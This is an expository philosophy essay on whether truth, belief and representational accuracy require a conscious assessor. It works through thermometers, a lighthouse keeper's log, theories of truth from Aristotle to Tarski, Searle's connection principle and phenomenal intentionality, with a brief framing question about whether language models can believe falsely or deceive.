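# Does accurate representation require a conscious assessor? Truth, belief and non-conscious systems

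## What does it mean to say that a belief is accurate?

In philosophy, a belief is the attitude a person has when she takes something to be the case, such as that there is a mug on the desk or that it will rain tonight. The belief is accurate, or true, if the world is the way she takes it to be, and inaccurate, or false, if it isn't. Nearly everyone accepts this, but philosophers disagree about what is required for the words "accurate" and "inaccurate" to apply at all. Some hold that they apply only to a conscious being, one that can judge how its beliefs compare with the world. Others hold that states of animals, instruments and machines can be right or wrong even if nobody is aware of them. The answer affects how literally to take the claim that a language model (the kind of computer program behind a chatbot) believes something false or has deceived its user.

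A person can believe something without thinking about it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) points out, an ordinary adult believes a vast number of things but can think about only a few of them at a time. She believes that she has a head, for example, even when her mind is on something else.

### A belief, its content and the world

Galileo believed that the earth moves. His belief was a state of Galileo that ended when he died. Its content, that the earth moves, is something many people believe today, whether they express it in Italian or in English. The earth itself was moving before anyone had a view about it. The example comes from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, which gives the general rule that a belief that a is F is true if and only if a is F. A belief's truth condition is how the world must be for the belief to be true.

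Some contents are not yes-or-no in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* gives the examples of a visual experience of a ripe strawberry as red, which is accurate, and an image of George W. Bush with dreadlocks, which is inaccurate. Neither is a sentence, so wider terms help. A representation is any state that stands for something and presents it as being a certain way. Its content is how it presents things as being, and its accuracy condition is how the world must be for it to be accurate. A state misrepresents the world when it represents the world as being a way it is not.

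An instrument is a simpler case than a person. A thermometer that nobody is looking at reads 19 degrees in a room that is at 21. Few people would say the thermometer has a belief, but it has a state (the height of the mercury) with a content (that the room is at 19 degrees), and that content is inaccurate because the room is warmer.

The mercury in a thermometer represents temperature, even though its height also correlates with many other things. The philosopher Fred Dretske's explanation, which McIntyre (1999) sets out in *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, is that a system represents a property only if it has the function of indicating that property. A long run of readings below zero may be a good sign that sweater sales will rise, but thermometers don't represent sweater sales because indicating them isn't their function. Which room the reading is about depends instead on where the thermometer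 hangs. McIntyre gives the example of a speedometer with its needle at 50, which represents whatever car it is in as going 50 kph. If that car is going 60, the speedometer misrepresents its speed.

Now suppose someone warms the bulb with a thumb until the mercury stands at 21. The reading is now accurate, but the room's temperature hasn't changed. Changing a belief likewise doesn't directly change what the belief is about. The essay *The Useful Idea of Truth* describes an imaginary computer whose memory holds a 98% probability that it is daytime and the sky is clear. The computer can overwrite that record, but doing so won't change what its camera picks up at the window. Beliefs do change the world indirectly, through what people do because of them. A man who believes he can fly may step off a cliff because of that belief, but it won't affect how he falls.

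Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so if the two don't match, the belief is at fault. With a desire, the world is supposed to fit it, so a mismatch leaves the desire unsatisfied but not mistaken. Elizabeth Anscombe's example was a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists have butter on them but the basket has margarine in it, the shopper has made a mistake in what he bought, and the detective has made a mistake in what he wrote.

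Both directions of fit appear if somebody wires the thermometer to a heater and sets the dial to 21. The dial setting acts like a desire and the reading like a belief. Because the thermometer reads two degrees low, the heater comes on when the room is already warm enough and runs until the reading reaches 21, when the room is at 23. The error is in the reading, not the setting, and it overheats the room even though nobody is in it.

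### Being wrong and being found wrong

On the face of it, the reading is inaccurate because the thermometer indicates 19 degrees and the room is at 21. Judging the reading inaccurate is a separate event, which may never happen. It requires an assessor, meaning whoever or whatever compares a representation with evidence about the world and decides whether it is accurate. A caretaker, for example, might check the thermometer against a second one. Her verdict would also be a representation with its own accuracy condition, and it could be wrong. If her thermometer also runs two degrees low, she will judge the first one accurate. The assessor need not be a person. A control system that compares the sensors in a building and flags any that disagrees with the rest does the same job, at least in outline.

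To judge its own accuracy, the thermometer would have to register its reading as a reading, have some other evidence about the room, and compare the two. A mercury tube can do none of this. An electronic thermometer with two sensors and a warning light comes closer, though whether it thereby judges anything is debatable.

A well-known test from developmental psychology shows how much assessing a belief adds to having one. A child watches a girl called Sally hide a marble in a basket and leave the room, after which a second girl, Anne, moves the marble to a box. The child must then say where Sally will look when she comes back. According to *The Useful Idea of Truth*, children over four typically answer "the basket" and younger ones "the box". Both groups keep track of where the marble is, but the older children also keep track of where Sally thinks it is, so they can notice that her belief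 no longer matches the marble's location.

The usual definitions of belief leave unclear whether a believer needs the concept of truth. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. On a thick reading, that means considering a claim and judging it to be true, which would require every believer to have the concept of truth. On a thin reading, to regard "the room is at 19 degrees" as true is just to take the room to be at 19 degrees, which involves no thought about thoughts. *The Useful Idea of Truth* supports the thin reading. It argues that animals were being surprised and changing their minds before there were words, and that a creature needs a general idea of truth only when it wants to improve how it forms beliefs. However, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many theorists require more, holding that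 part of what it is to believe something is to intend to believe truths.

### Original and derived intentionality

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, note that a belief can be about icebergs, but an iceberg is not about anything. The word is misleading because it suggests doing things on purpose. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, explains that an intention to meet a deadline has intentionality because it is about something, but beliefs and judgements have it just as much.

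Words, maps and fuel gauges are also about things, and they seem to get their aboutness from people. The blue line on a map is about a river because someone drew it to show the river. Aboutness acquired in this way is called derived intentionality. Original intentionality is aboutness that does not come from the aboutness of any other state, and thoughts are the usual candidates for it.

The thermometer looks like a clear case of the derived kind. Say it reads 19 in a room that is at 21 degrees. If someone moves the scale down by two degrees, the thermometer reads 21 and is accurate, although the mercury hasn't moved and the room is no warmer. The earlier reading was therefore an error partly because of the scale, which a person put there.

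Dennett and Haugeland make the same point with a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. If a worthless slug triggers its "accept" state, the machine has made a mistake. But if the machine is moved to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, thickness and metal as the quarter, its owners will want the same state to detect quarter-balboas, and American quarters will count as slugs. Whether the machine has made a mistake therefore depends on what its designers, owners and users want it for.

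A thermometer's reading can be inaccurate even when nobody is there to read it. The thermometer has content because someone made it and marked it for a purpose, and that person may have been dead for forty years. Derived content requires only that minds were involved somewhere in its history.

Philosophers dispute whether the distinction marks a real difference. Dennett and Haugeland think the most promising approach is to treat mental states as representations but deny that their aboutness is original, even if the intuition that it is original is strong. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) argues that Dennett's case against original intentionality fails for the contents of thoughts. If thoughts do have original intentionality, its source still needs explaining, and rival explanations appeal to factors such as conscious experience, causal connections and biological function.

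### Phenomenal consciousness

Someone who walks into a room at 21 degrees feels the warmth. There is something it is like for her to feel it, which philosophers call phenomenal consciousness. The phrase "something it is like" comes from Thomas Nagel, who argued in *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974) that a creature is conscious if and only if there is something it is like, for the creature itself, to be that creature. He added that the usual functional accounts of the mind, which describe what mental states do, are all logically compatible with the absence of any experience.

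The same woman can also use the information that the room is warm. She takes off her jumper, works out that the heating must have been on, and mentions it to a colleague. Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, calls this access-consciousness. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for use in reasoning, in the rational control of action and in speech. Block gives speech the least weight of the three because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

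Experiencing something and having it available for reasoning and report normally go together, which is why people confuse them. Block separates them by imagining each without the other. Some people with damage to the visual cortex have a blind area in which they report seeing nothing. Block imagines one who simply finds himself knowing that there is a horizontal line in that area, much as the answer to a problem can pop into one's head. He can reason about the line and report it, but he has no visual experience of it. Block's opposite case is someone deep in conversation who realises at noon that a pneumatic drill has been roaring outside for some time. In his view, she was experiencing the noise all along, but it became available to her for reasoning and report only at noon.

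These cases are weaker evidence than they may seem, because Block admits that he knows of no actual case of access without experience. Someone could also redescribe the drill case by saying that the woman did not experience the noise until she noticed it. But the cases do show that access and experience are different ideas, which is enough for the present question. A building's computer can hold the information that a room is at 21 degrees, use it to plan the heating and display it on a screen. The information is then available in a sense, but whether there is anything it is like to be the computer remains an open question. From here on, "consciousness" means phenomenal consciousness unless otherwise stated.

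### Accuracy by degrees

So far accuracy has been mostly all or nothing, but a thermometer that is two degrees out is plainly doing better than one that is ten degrees out. Beliefs have degrees of their own, because people hold them with more or less confidence. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). The commonest way to measure the accuracy of a credence is the Brier score, which bears the name of the meteorologist Glenn Brier:

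Brier score = (credence − truth value)²

The truth value is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. A credence of 0.8 in rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. A credence of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The imaginary computer, which assigns 98% to a clear daytime sky, scores 0.0004 if it is right. If someone has moved it to the other side of the world, where it is night, it scores 0.9604, close to the worst possible score of 1.

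Squaring the error gives a forecaster a reason to announce her real credence. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.8 and she is considering announcing some other number, c. Judged by her own credence, her expected score is 0.8(1 − c)² + 0.2c². This is lowest, and so best, when c is 0.8, where it comes to 0.16. If she announces certainty of rain instead, she expects 0.2.

The formula's only inputs are a credence and the weather, so it doesn't refer to consciousness or to anyone doing the calculation. But the formula can't show that a system has credences in the first place. A number in a computer's memory might be a credence only because people use it as one, just as the height of the mercury in a thermometer is a temperature reading because people use it that way.

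### Four claims

People who think accuracy needs a conscious assessor usually reason that a machine can't be wrong about anything, because there is nobody in it to whom being right could matter, and so it can't lie either. This single thought contains at least four claims.

1. Truth needs someone to judge it.
2. Content needs consciousness.
3. Belief needs a grasp of error.
4. Deception needs belief.

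People tend to accept or reject these claims together, but someone can consistently accept one without the others. A philosopher might think of truth as a kind of verdict, so that the unwatched reading of 19 is neither accurate nor inaccurate until an assessor has compared it with the room. She can still allow that the assessor could be an unconscious computer, that evolution has given content to the inner states of some wholly unconscious creature, and that a dog has beliefs although it never wonders whether it is mistaken.

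Someone else might hold that nothing is about anything unless there is conscious experience behind it. On this view, the thermometer's content comes from people. But the view still allows that if a conscious dog believes there is a bone under the sofa, and the bone has gone, the dog's belief is false even though no one is there to judge it and the dog has no concept of error. The view does imply that a system with no consciousness anywhere behind it cannot have beliefs, because beliefs have contents.

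A third philosopher could deny that the dog has a belief, because she thinks a believer must understand that it might be wrong. She can still agree that the thermometer in the empty room is inaccurate, and that there can be content without consciousness. On her view, an unconscious machine that understood it could be mistaken could be a believer, even though the dog is not.

Any of these people can also deny that deception requires belief. Birds leave the harmless hoverfly alone because it has the stripes of a wasp. Anyone who counts this as deception already accepts that deception doesn't require belief, since the fly need not believe anything about wasps or birds. Someone who thinks deception does require belief must also show that machines have no beliefs before concluding that they can't deceive.

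## Can something be true if nobody judges that it is?

A lighthouse keeper writes in his log that the lamp went out at 3.10 in the morning. His clock is ten minutes slow, so the lamp went out at 3.20. He dies the following week, and nobody ever reads the entry or asks when the lamp failed. Most people would say the entry was false from the moment he wrote it. Someone who thinks truth and falsity need an assessor has to say it was neither, because nobody ever compared it with what happened.

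How plausible that sounds depends partly on which things one takes to be true or false, which philosophers call truth-bearers. Sentences are an obvious candidate, but "I am hungry" is true when one person says it and false when another does. W. V. Quine therefore argued that truth and falsity belong mainly to particular utterances. If writing counts as an utterance, the entry behind the cupboard is still a truth-bearer, but on this view almost nothing was true before there were speakers. Other philosophers prefer propositions, the contents that different sentences and beliefs can share. A proposition about the lamp could be true even if nobody had put it into words. Beliefs are another candidate, and the keeper still had his belief about the lamp while he slept.

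The remaining candidate is the judgement, the act of concluding that something is so. A judgement needs somebody to make it, so anyone who counts only judgements as true or false will think it obvious that truth needs a judge. Here that judge is the keeper, who judged that the lamp went out at 3.10. An inspector who later judges that the keeper got the time wrong is assessing the keeper's judgement. The claim that accuracy needs an assessor is about the inspector, and it doesn't follow from any of these views about truth-bearers.

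### Truth without a verdict

Aristotle's definition of truth in the *Metaphysics* requires only a speaker and a world. Someone speaks truly if she says of what is that it is, or of what is not that it is not, and falsely if she says the opposite. He was arguing against people who held that whatever appears to someone is true, and who asked who could judge which of us is healthy and so perceives correctly. Aristotle thought this was like puzzling over whether we are awake. He also doubted that his opponents believed their own view, because a man in Libya who imagines one night that he is in Athens doesn't set off for the concert hall. He added that if everything were relative to opinion, nothing could come into being unless somebody thought of it first. In a later book of the *Metaphysics*, he says that we are right to call a man pale because he is pale, and that our thinking so truly doesn't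 make him pale.

The logician Alfred Tarski wanted something more exact. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, proposed a test that any definition of truth should pass. Take a sentence, p, and a name for that sentence, X. The definition must imply every equivalence of this form:

X is true if and only if p.

According to Tarski's equivalence, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. This seemingly trivial equivalence causes trouble for the view that truth needs an assessor. Suppose a sentence is true only if somebody judges that it is. Then the lamp went out at 3.20 only if somebody judges that "the lamp went out at 3.20" is true. Nobody ever judged that sentence to be true, so it follows that the lamp did not go out at 3.20. But it did go out then, and the absence of a judgment could not have prevented it.

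There are two ways to resist this argument. One is to reject the equivalence and say that the lamp went out at 3.20 but that it isn't true that it did. It is hard to see what "true" would then mean, though Martin Heidegger came close to saying this, for reasons given below. The other is to accept that the lamp's going out depends on a mind. The philosopher Hilary Putnam points out that Tarski's theory claims to be neutral between realism, on which the world is as it is regardless of what anyone thinks, and idealism, on which it depends on minds. A thoroughgoing idealist can accept all of Tarski's equivalences, but if she wants truth to depend on verdicts, she must also hold that lamps and snow depend on them.

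The German logician Gottlob Frege argued in his essay "The Thought" (1918) that truth does not depend on anyone's judgment. By a thought he meant a content, such as Pythagoras's theorem, rather than an episode in somebody's head. *The Extremely Special Third Realm* quotes him calling the theorem "timelessly true, true independently of whether anyone takes it to be true". He concluded that thoughts belong to a "third realm", separate from both the physical world and anyone's inner life.

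Many people find the third realm hard to believe in, partly because it is unclear how a brain could be in touch with it. But most of the case for independence does not depend on it. The keeper's entry was ink on paper and his belief was a state he was in, so both existed and could be false. Frege's realm matters for truths that nobody wrote down or believed, such as the exact number of waves that broke on the rocks that night.

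### Three attempts to tie truth to minds

In the 1250s, Thomas Aquinas defined truth as the conformity of thing and intellect. In *Question One*, the opening part of his *De Veritate*, he compares the word "true" to the word "healthy". An animal is healthy in the primary sense, and a medicine is called healthy only because it makes animals healthy. In the same way, truth belongs first to an intellect, and other things are true or false only through their relation to one. We call a metal false gold because its appearance is likely to make people mistake it for gold. Aquinas held that if things existed without any intellects, which he thought impossible, there would be no truth.

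Aquinas discusses an objection from Augustine that leads him away from the claim that truth needs an assessor. Augustine had argued that if "true" meant "being as it is seen", rocks hidden deep in the earth would not be true. Aquinas agrees that truth doesn't depend on any human being seeing it, though he thinks God sees the rocks. He adds that the truth in a human mind depends on how things are, not on what the person thinks, just as the light in the air depends on the sun.

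He is more explicit in the ninth article, *Whether truth is in sense*, where he says that the senses have truth, since they judge things as they are, but don't know the truth by which they judge. To know it, a power would have to reflect on its own act and grasp how that act corresponds to the thing, which requires knowing its own nature. Only an intellect can reflect on itself this completely. Fire doesn't know that it is heating anything, and sight registers that it is seeing but doesn't know what seeing is.

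Aquinas also thought that the senses can be wrong. One argument he considers in *Question One* concerns a white object seen through green glass. Sight takes it to be green, whether or not a higher judgement is there to detect the error. He accepts that sight can err when something is wrong with the eye or what lies between it and the object. He also credits animals, which in his view have no intellect, with a natural power of estimation that sometimes misjudges. So although he ties truth to minds, he doesn't think a state has to be examined before it can be true or false. He thinks self-examination is needed to know that one is right.

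Franz Brentano, the Austrian philosopher who brought the word "intentionality" back into use, tied truth to judgement more closely. In *The True and the Evident*, a collection published posthumously in 1930, he objects that we could compare a judgement with a thing only if we already knew the thing. He starts instead from judgements made with evidence, whose correctness is plain to the person as she makes them, such as her judgement that she is now thinking. Any other judgement is true if it agrees with what someone who judged the matter with evidence would say. A person who judges from habit or prejudice can therefore be right even if the correctness of her judgement is not plain to her.

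Brentano appeals to how someone with insight would judge, so he can say that the keeper was wrong even though nobody checked. But the natural explanation for why such a judge would deny that the lamp went out at 3.10 is that it went out at 3.20. In that case the keeper is wrong because of when the lamp went out, and the ideal judge merely gets the time right. Brentano's theory does make truth depend on consciousness in another way, because he thought that only judgements are true or false in the strict sense and that every mental act is conscious. This restricts which states can be true or false, but it doesn't require an assessor.

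In section 44 of *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger says that there is truth only as long as there is Dasein, his word for the kind of being that we are, to which things show up as being one way or another. He meant by "truth" something like the uncovering of things, so on his view Newton's laws were not true before Newton discovered them. He didn't mean that they were false until then, or that the planets moved differently.

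If "true" means "uncovered", Heidegger is right that nothing was true before there was anyone to uncover it. This is compatible with Aristotle's account, on which to speak truly is to say of what is that it is. The planets already moved as Newton would later describe, so anyone who had stated his laws a thousand years earlier would have spoken truly in Aristotle's sense. Heidegger's claim also doesn't support the view that the log entry is neither true nor false without an inspector, because the keeper was himself the kind of being Heidegger requires.

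### Can anyone get outside her own head to check?

Many people are drawn to the idea that truth needs an assessor because they think nobody can compare a belief with the world directly. *The Useful Idea of Truth* describes this problem in terms of maps and territory. Suppose an inspector wants to check the keeper's belief about the lamp. She has to compare what she thinks he believed with what she thinks happened, and both are her own beliefs. If she checks one of her own beliefs, she compares what she thinks she believes with what she thinks the world is like. Calling a belief true can then seem to mean only that it agrees with one's own beliefs.

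The essay replies that a person's beliefs determine what she expects but not what happens to her next, which depends on the world. Suppose she believes her shoelace is tied when it isn't. Light bounces off the lace into her eye and starts a chain of nerve signals, which gives her brain information that conflicts with her belief. She compares the two inside her head, but the new information came from outside it.

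An opponent can answer that all a believer ever has is more experience. He might then define truth without reference to the outside world, saying that a belief is true to the extent that it predicts what the believer will experience. This definition is attractive because it assumes very little, and it still lets a person infer that there is an external world if her experience supports that. But it gives odd results when someone's experience is limited. If a man looks at a stopped clock only once a day, at exactly the time it shows, his belief that the clock is working predicts his experience perfectly. The definition therefore counts his belief as true, even though the clock is stopped.

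*The Useful Idea of Truth* gives a more extreme example. Someone sends a photon into the gap between galaxies. Because the universe is expanding, the photon eventually gets so far away that nothing could ever come back from it, and from then on nobody's experience could depend on whether it still exists. Yet the claim that it vanishes once it is out of reach seems false. The question can also matter in practice, because if we were about to send colonists that far, we would want to know whether things go on existing out there.

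Another example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A large enough grid can contain patterns that work as computers. One such pattern might be able to reason, and might conclude that there is a complete list of which cells are on. It would be right, even though it could never write the list out, since it is only a small part of the grid. Its conclusion is right because of the state of the cells, which would be the same if the grid were running on a computer in an empty building. So the example doesn't depend on our picturing the grid from outside, even though we are doing so.

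The reasoning from the privacy of checking to the need for an assessor goes like this:

1. Only a mind can check whether a belief fits the world.
2. So without a mind, nobody can find out whether a belief is accurate.
3. So unless a mind checks it, a belief is not accurate.

The last step doesn't follow. Only someone who counts the eggs in a nest can find out how many there are, but a nest that nobody visits still contains some number of eggs. The conclusion follows only if we add that nothing is true unless somebody finds out that it is, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. The starting point is also doubtful if something like a building's control system can be an assessor.

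A more cautious claim is that every truth is knowable, meaning that somebody could come to know it. The time the lamp failed is knowable in this sense, because anyone in the room with a good clock could have noted it. But in 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that the cautious claim implies the bold one. Suppose that p is true and nobody ever knows it. Then the longer statement "p is true and nobody ever knows that p" is also true. If every truth is knowable, somebody could know this longer truth. She would then know that p, which would make the second half of the statement false. Nobody can know something false, so nobody could know the longer truth. If every truth is knowable, then, there can be no truth that nobody ever knows.

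Defenders of the cautious claim have replied by exempting truths like the longer one from it, or by giving up some standard rules of logic. Even if one of these replies works, the remaining claim requires only a possible assessor, so the keeper's entry can be false without an actual assessor.

### Who assesses the assessor?

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that accuracy does need an assessment. An inspector finds the log, looks up the coastguard's record, and concludes that the entry is wrong. Like the caretaker with her second thermometer, she could be mistaken, and it would be strange if a mistaken verdict could settle whether the entry was accurate. So her verdict has to be accurate as well. But then, by the same rule, it needs an assessment of its own, which must also be accurate, and so on:

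the entry is accurate or inaccurate only if verdict 1 is accurate, which requires that verdict 2 is accurate, which requires that verdict 3 is accurate …

If accuracy needs an assessment, a log is accurate only if someone has assessed it, and that verdict must be assessed in turn. There have only ever been finitely many verdicts, so the series ends with one that nobody has assessed. On this view, that verdict isn't accurate, so neither is the verdict that depends on it, and so on back to the log. The view therefore implies that nothing has ever been accurate or inaccurate. Having two inspectors vouch for each other doesn't help, because they may both be using bad clocks.

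Some infinite series are harmless. Aristotle noticed that if a statement is true, then it is true that it is true, and so on without end. This series is harmless because everything in it follows from the first statement, which is true because of how the world is. In the inspector's series, by contrast, each verdict depends on the next.

Frege used a similar argument against defining truth as correspondence. He said that to decide whether an idea corresponds to reality, we would have to ask whether it is *true* that it corresponds, which raises the same question again. Critics have replied that an idea can correspond to reality without anybody first deciding that it does. That seems right, and it answers the objection to Aristotle's definition, but it can't defend the assessor view, which requires somebody to decide.

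The best way to stop the series of assessors would be with a judgement that guarantees its own correctness, and consciousness might make such a judgement possible. When a woman in pain judges that she is in pain, it seems absurd to ask her to check. Perhaps a conscious judgement of this sort needs no further assessor, while an unconscious machine's verdict always does.

Even if some judgements certify themselves, they cover very little. Aquinas holds that sense always gives the intellect a true judgement about its own condition but not always about the condition of things. The inspector may be unable to go wrong about how the coastguard's record looks to her, but she can easily go wrong about when the lamp failed. Attending to her own experience won't reveal the mistake, because, as *The Useful Idea of Truth* observes, a false belief feels the same from the inside as a true one until something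 tests it. And even if she is guaranteed to be right when she judges that she is in pain, the judgement is true because she is in pain, not because she has made it.

Sometimes a verdict makes something so. If the rules of a game say that a player is out when the umpire gives her out, the umpire's decision settles the matter and no further official has to confirm it. Aquinas gives God's intellect a similar but larger role in *Question One*, where he says that it measures things and nothing measures it, because things come from it as a work of art comes from an artist. That would end the series, but only because God makes the world and doesn't have to compare anything with it. And since God's knowledge extends to everything, including a log behind a cupboard, the keeper's entry would be false whether or not any human being or machine ever looked at it.

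### Meaning comes first

All this assumes that the entry is about the lamp. Tarski's equivalence likewise assumes a meaning for the sentence "snow is white". If English speakers had used "snow" as their word for coal, the same sentence would have been false, though snow would still have been white. *Question One* reports a distinction that Anselm, the eleventh-century theologian, drew between what a statement means and whether things are as it says. The statement "Socrates sits" has the meaning people gave it whether or not Socrates is sitting, but it is true in a further sense only if he is.

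The statement about Socrates can be true without anyone checking it, but people had to give its words their meaning. The keeper's marks, like the blue line on a map, have only derived intentionality. If wind and water had scratched the same marks on a rock in a world that never had people, the marks would have been neither true nor false, because they wouldn't have meant anything.

Assessing a statement also does not guarantee that it has content. *The Useful Idea of Truth* describes a literature professor who teaches that an author called Elaine is a "post-utopian" and marks a student wrong for denying it. The professor has judged the answer, but if "post-utopian" is only a phrase he memorised to please his own professor, the student may have had nothing to get wrong.

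So accuracy might still require conscious beings to give a state its meaning, even if it doesn't require them to judge whether the state is right. That is easy to accept for written words, but much less obvious for the belief the keeper had before he wrote, since he didn't have to interpret that belief for it to be about the lamp.

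## Does a state need consciousness to be about anything?

Some philosophers think consciousness explains how the lighthouse keeper's belief could be about the lamp without anyone interpreting the belief. They hold that a state has content only if it is conscious or gets its content from something conscious. If they are right, a machine whose states meet neither condition can't represent anything accurately or inaccurately.

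Most beliefs are unconscious most of the time. While he played cards or slept, the keeper still believed that his lamp burned paraffin. Anyone who thinks content depends on consciousness must either explain how such a belief gets its content or deny that it has any.

### Searle's connection principle

John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, gave the best-known explanation. In *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science* (1990), he argued that every unconscious intentional state must be accessible to consciousness in principle, which he called the connection principle. The keeper's belief about paraffin meets this requirement because he could bring it to mind whenever he liked. The principle excludes the unconscious rules that many linguists and psychologists use to explain how people speak and see, because on those theories nobody could ever bring the rules to mind.

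The argument depends on what Searle calls aspectual shape. People always represent a thing as something or other. A woman can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O, perhaps because she thinks H2O is a kind of bleach, even though water is H2O. She wants the stuff in the glass as water, and if she wanted it as H2O she would have a different desire. The argument has six steps:

1. Intrinsic intentionality (Searle's term for original intentionality) differs from "as-if" intentionality, which people attribute when they say that a dry lawn is thirsty. Only the intrinsic kind is genuinely mental.
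2. Intrinsic intentional states, whether conscious or unconscious, always have an aspectual shape.
3. Facts about behaviour and neurons, described from the outside, never fully determine a state's aspectual shape.
4. While a mental state is unconscious, it consists entirely of neurophysiology.
5. An unconscious intentional state must therefore be one that could be a conscious thought or experience.
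6. The unconscious mind therefore consists of features of the brain that can cause conscious thoughts.

Suppose the woman's desire for water is unconscious. It must still be a desire for water and not for H2O, but at that moment it is only activity in her neurons, and Searle thinks nothing about neurons could make it a desire for one rather than the other. He answers that the same activity could cause a conscious desire, which would be for water. Kriegel (2003), in *Is Intentionality Dependent upon Consciousness?*, explains the idea with someone who unconsciously believes that the evening star is beautiful. The evening star and the morning star are both Venus. Her belief is about Venus as the evening star because that is how she would think of it if the belief became conscious. If the belief could never become conscious, there would be no fact about whether it was about Venus as the evening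 star or as the morning star.

The third step is the most controversial. In its favour, the woman's behaviour does not seem to settle whether she wants water or H2O, because every time she reaches for one she also reaches for the other. Asking her helps only if we already know what she means by the words. A scientist might find neurons that fire whenever she wants water, but he would have learned to interpret them by relying on what she consciously wants.

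Kriegel objects that Searle never explains how a conscious state gets its aspectual shape. If some subtle natural relation connects a person's brain to water as water, an unconscious brain state could stand in the same relation. Otherwise the shape comes from something outside nature, which most philosophers of mind would refuse to accept. Searle could reply that the natural relation includes whatever makes a state conscious, so an unconscious state couldn't stand in it, but he would then need to say what consciousness adds.

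In *The ontology of aspectual shape*, Kurthen and Linke (2010) accuse Searle of confusing three questions: whether there is a fact about a state's aspect, what makes it that aspect, and whether anyone experiences it. Facts about neurons might settle the first two, even if not the third.

Accuracy also may not need aspectual shape at all. Kriegel imagines a fish that detects a whale and flees. Perhaps nothing in the fish's brain settles whether it has detected a whale or undetached whale parts (the parts of a whale while they still make up a whale). He considers the view that the fish's state carries information, which explains why it flees, but has no genuine content. However, there are undetached whale parts wherever there is a whale, so if the fish fled from a boat, it seems to have got things wrong on either reading. Similarly, the belief that a glass contains water and the belief that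 it contains H2O are true in exactly the same circumstances. Other ambiguities do affect accuracy. If the fish's state could equally be about large dark shapes, it was accurate about the boat on that reading, so some fact has to favour one reading over the other.

Searle thought that many of the unconscious rules in cognitive science's theories of vision and language would turn out to be mechanisms that only look like rule-following. For example, when a person turns her head, her eyes move the other way and keep the scene steady. It is as if her brain were following a rule, but a reflex produces the movement, and the pattern is useful because it helps her see. On his view, a reflex can work badly but can't be mistaken, because it has no content.

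Ten years earlier, Searle had published a companion argument about computer programs, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the characters the book specifies, and gives answers as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding, since the man does everything that a computer running the program would do. He was attacking what he called strong AI. *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* (1990) quotes his definition of it as the view that the right program with the right inputs and outputs is sufficient for mental states. Critics reply that the whole system of man, book and room might understand Chinese, or that a robot might if its symbols had the right causal connections to things outside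 it. The connection principle would rule out understanding even in the robot if it could never be conscious.

### The phenomenal intentionality theory

Searle's view is one version of the phenomenal intentionality theory, according to which content comes from conscious experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016) distinguishes three forms of the theory.

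- **Strong:** every intentional state has its content purely because of what it is like to be in some conscious state or states.
- **Moderate:** every intentional state either has its content in that way or gets it at least partly from states that do.
- **Weak:** some intentional states have their content in that way.

Most defenders hold the moderate form. The weak form allows content that has nothing to do with consciousness. Even the strong and moderate forms, as the encyclopedia defines them, concern only the intentional states that actually exist. A defender can therefore accept that content without consciousness is possible but think that none exists. She can't then use the theory alone to rule out content in a new machine, because the machine might be the first counterexample. Searle's principle goes further, since it concerns what an unconscious state must be like to have content.

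One argument for the theory starts from accuracy. Charles Siewert describes an experience in which it looks to someone as if there is an X-shaped thing in a certain place. The way it looks to her is accurate if there is such a thing there and inaccurate if there isn't. She doesn't have to interpret the experience first, as she would an X on a map. Siewert concludes that the experience has an accuracy condition just because of what it is like. Brie Gertler objects that the content might instead explain the experience, by automatically producing it. Even if Siewert is right, he has shown only that experience is one source of content.

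Another argument aims to show that only experience could make content definite. Saul Kripke invented an operation called "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Imagine a woman who has never added a number as high as 57. Her past sums fit both operations, and on some views nothing in her brain or behaviour settles which of them she means by "plus". If she writes that 60 plus 7 is 67, that is accurate only if she means addition, since 60 quus 7 is 5. Defenders of the theory say that meaning one feels different from meaning the other, so her conscious experience settles what she means.

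This argument requires thoughts to have a feel of their own, beyond that of any mental images or inner speech that come with them. Terence Horgan and John Tienson give the example "Visiting relatives can be boring", which might be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. The words sound the same in the reader's head both times, but she may notice a difference as she switches between the two readings. Opponents think that passing images and feelings account for the difference. When Robert Wilson tested himself by thinking that George Bush was president, he had images of a speech on CNN. After a short break he had the same thought again, this time with nothing "distinctly Bush-like" about it.

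The feel of an experience might also be too limited to make content definite. Kripke denied that any special experience could make someone mean addition by "plus", since having it wouldn't settle what answer she should give in a new case. The argument also raises a problem for anyone who thinks the physical facts settle everything. As Adam Pautz points out, if content is definite and no physical facts make it definite, then something non-physical must.

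Mendelovici and Bourget (2022), in *Consciousness and Intentionality*, argue for the theory by criticising its rivals, mainly the tracking theory, which says that a state represents whatever it detects or has the function of carrying information about. When someone sees a tomato, her visual system plausibly tracks the way its surface reflects light. But she seems to see a vivid, warm quality, which is nothing like a way of reflecting light. They conclude that the content of her experience doesn't match what she tracks. A defender of the tracking theory can answer that redness is a way of reflecting light, and that seeing it doesn't reveal this. Mendelovici and Bourget's position also implies that if tomatoes don't really have the vivid quality, even someone with perfect eyesight sees their colour inaccurately.

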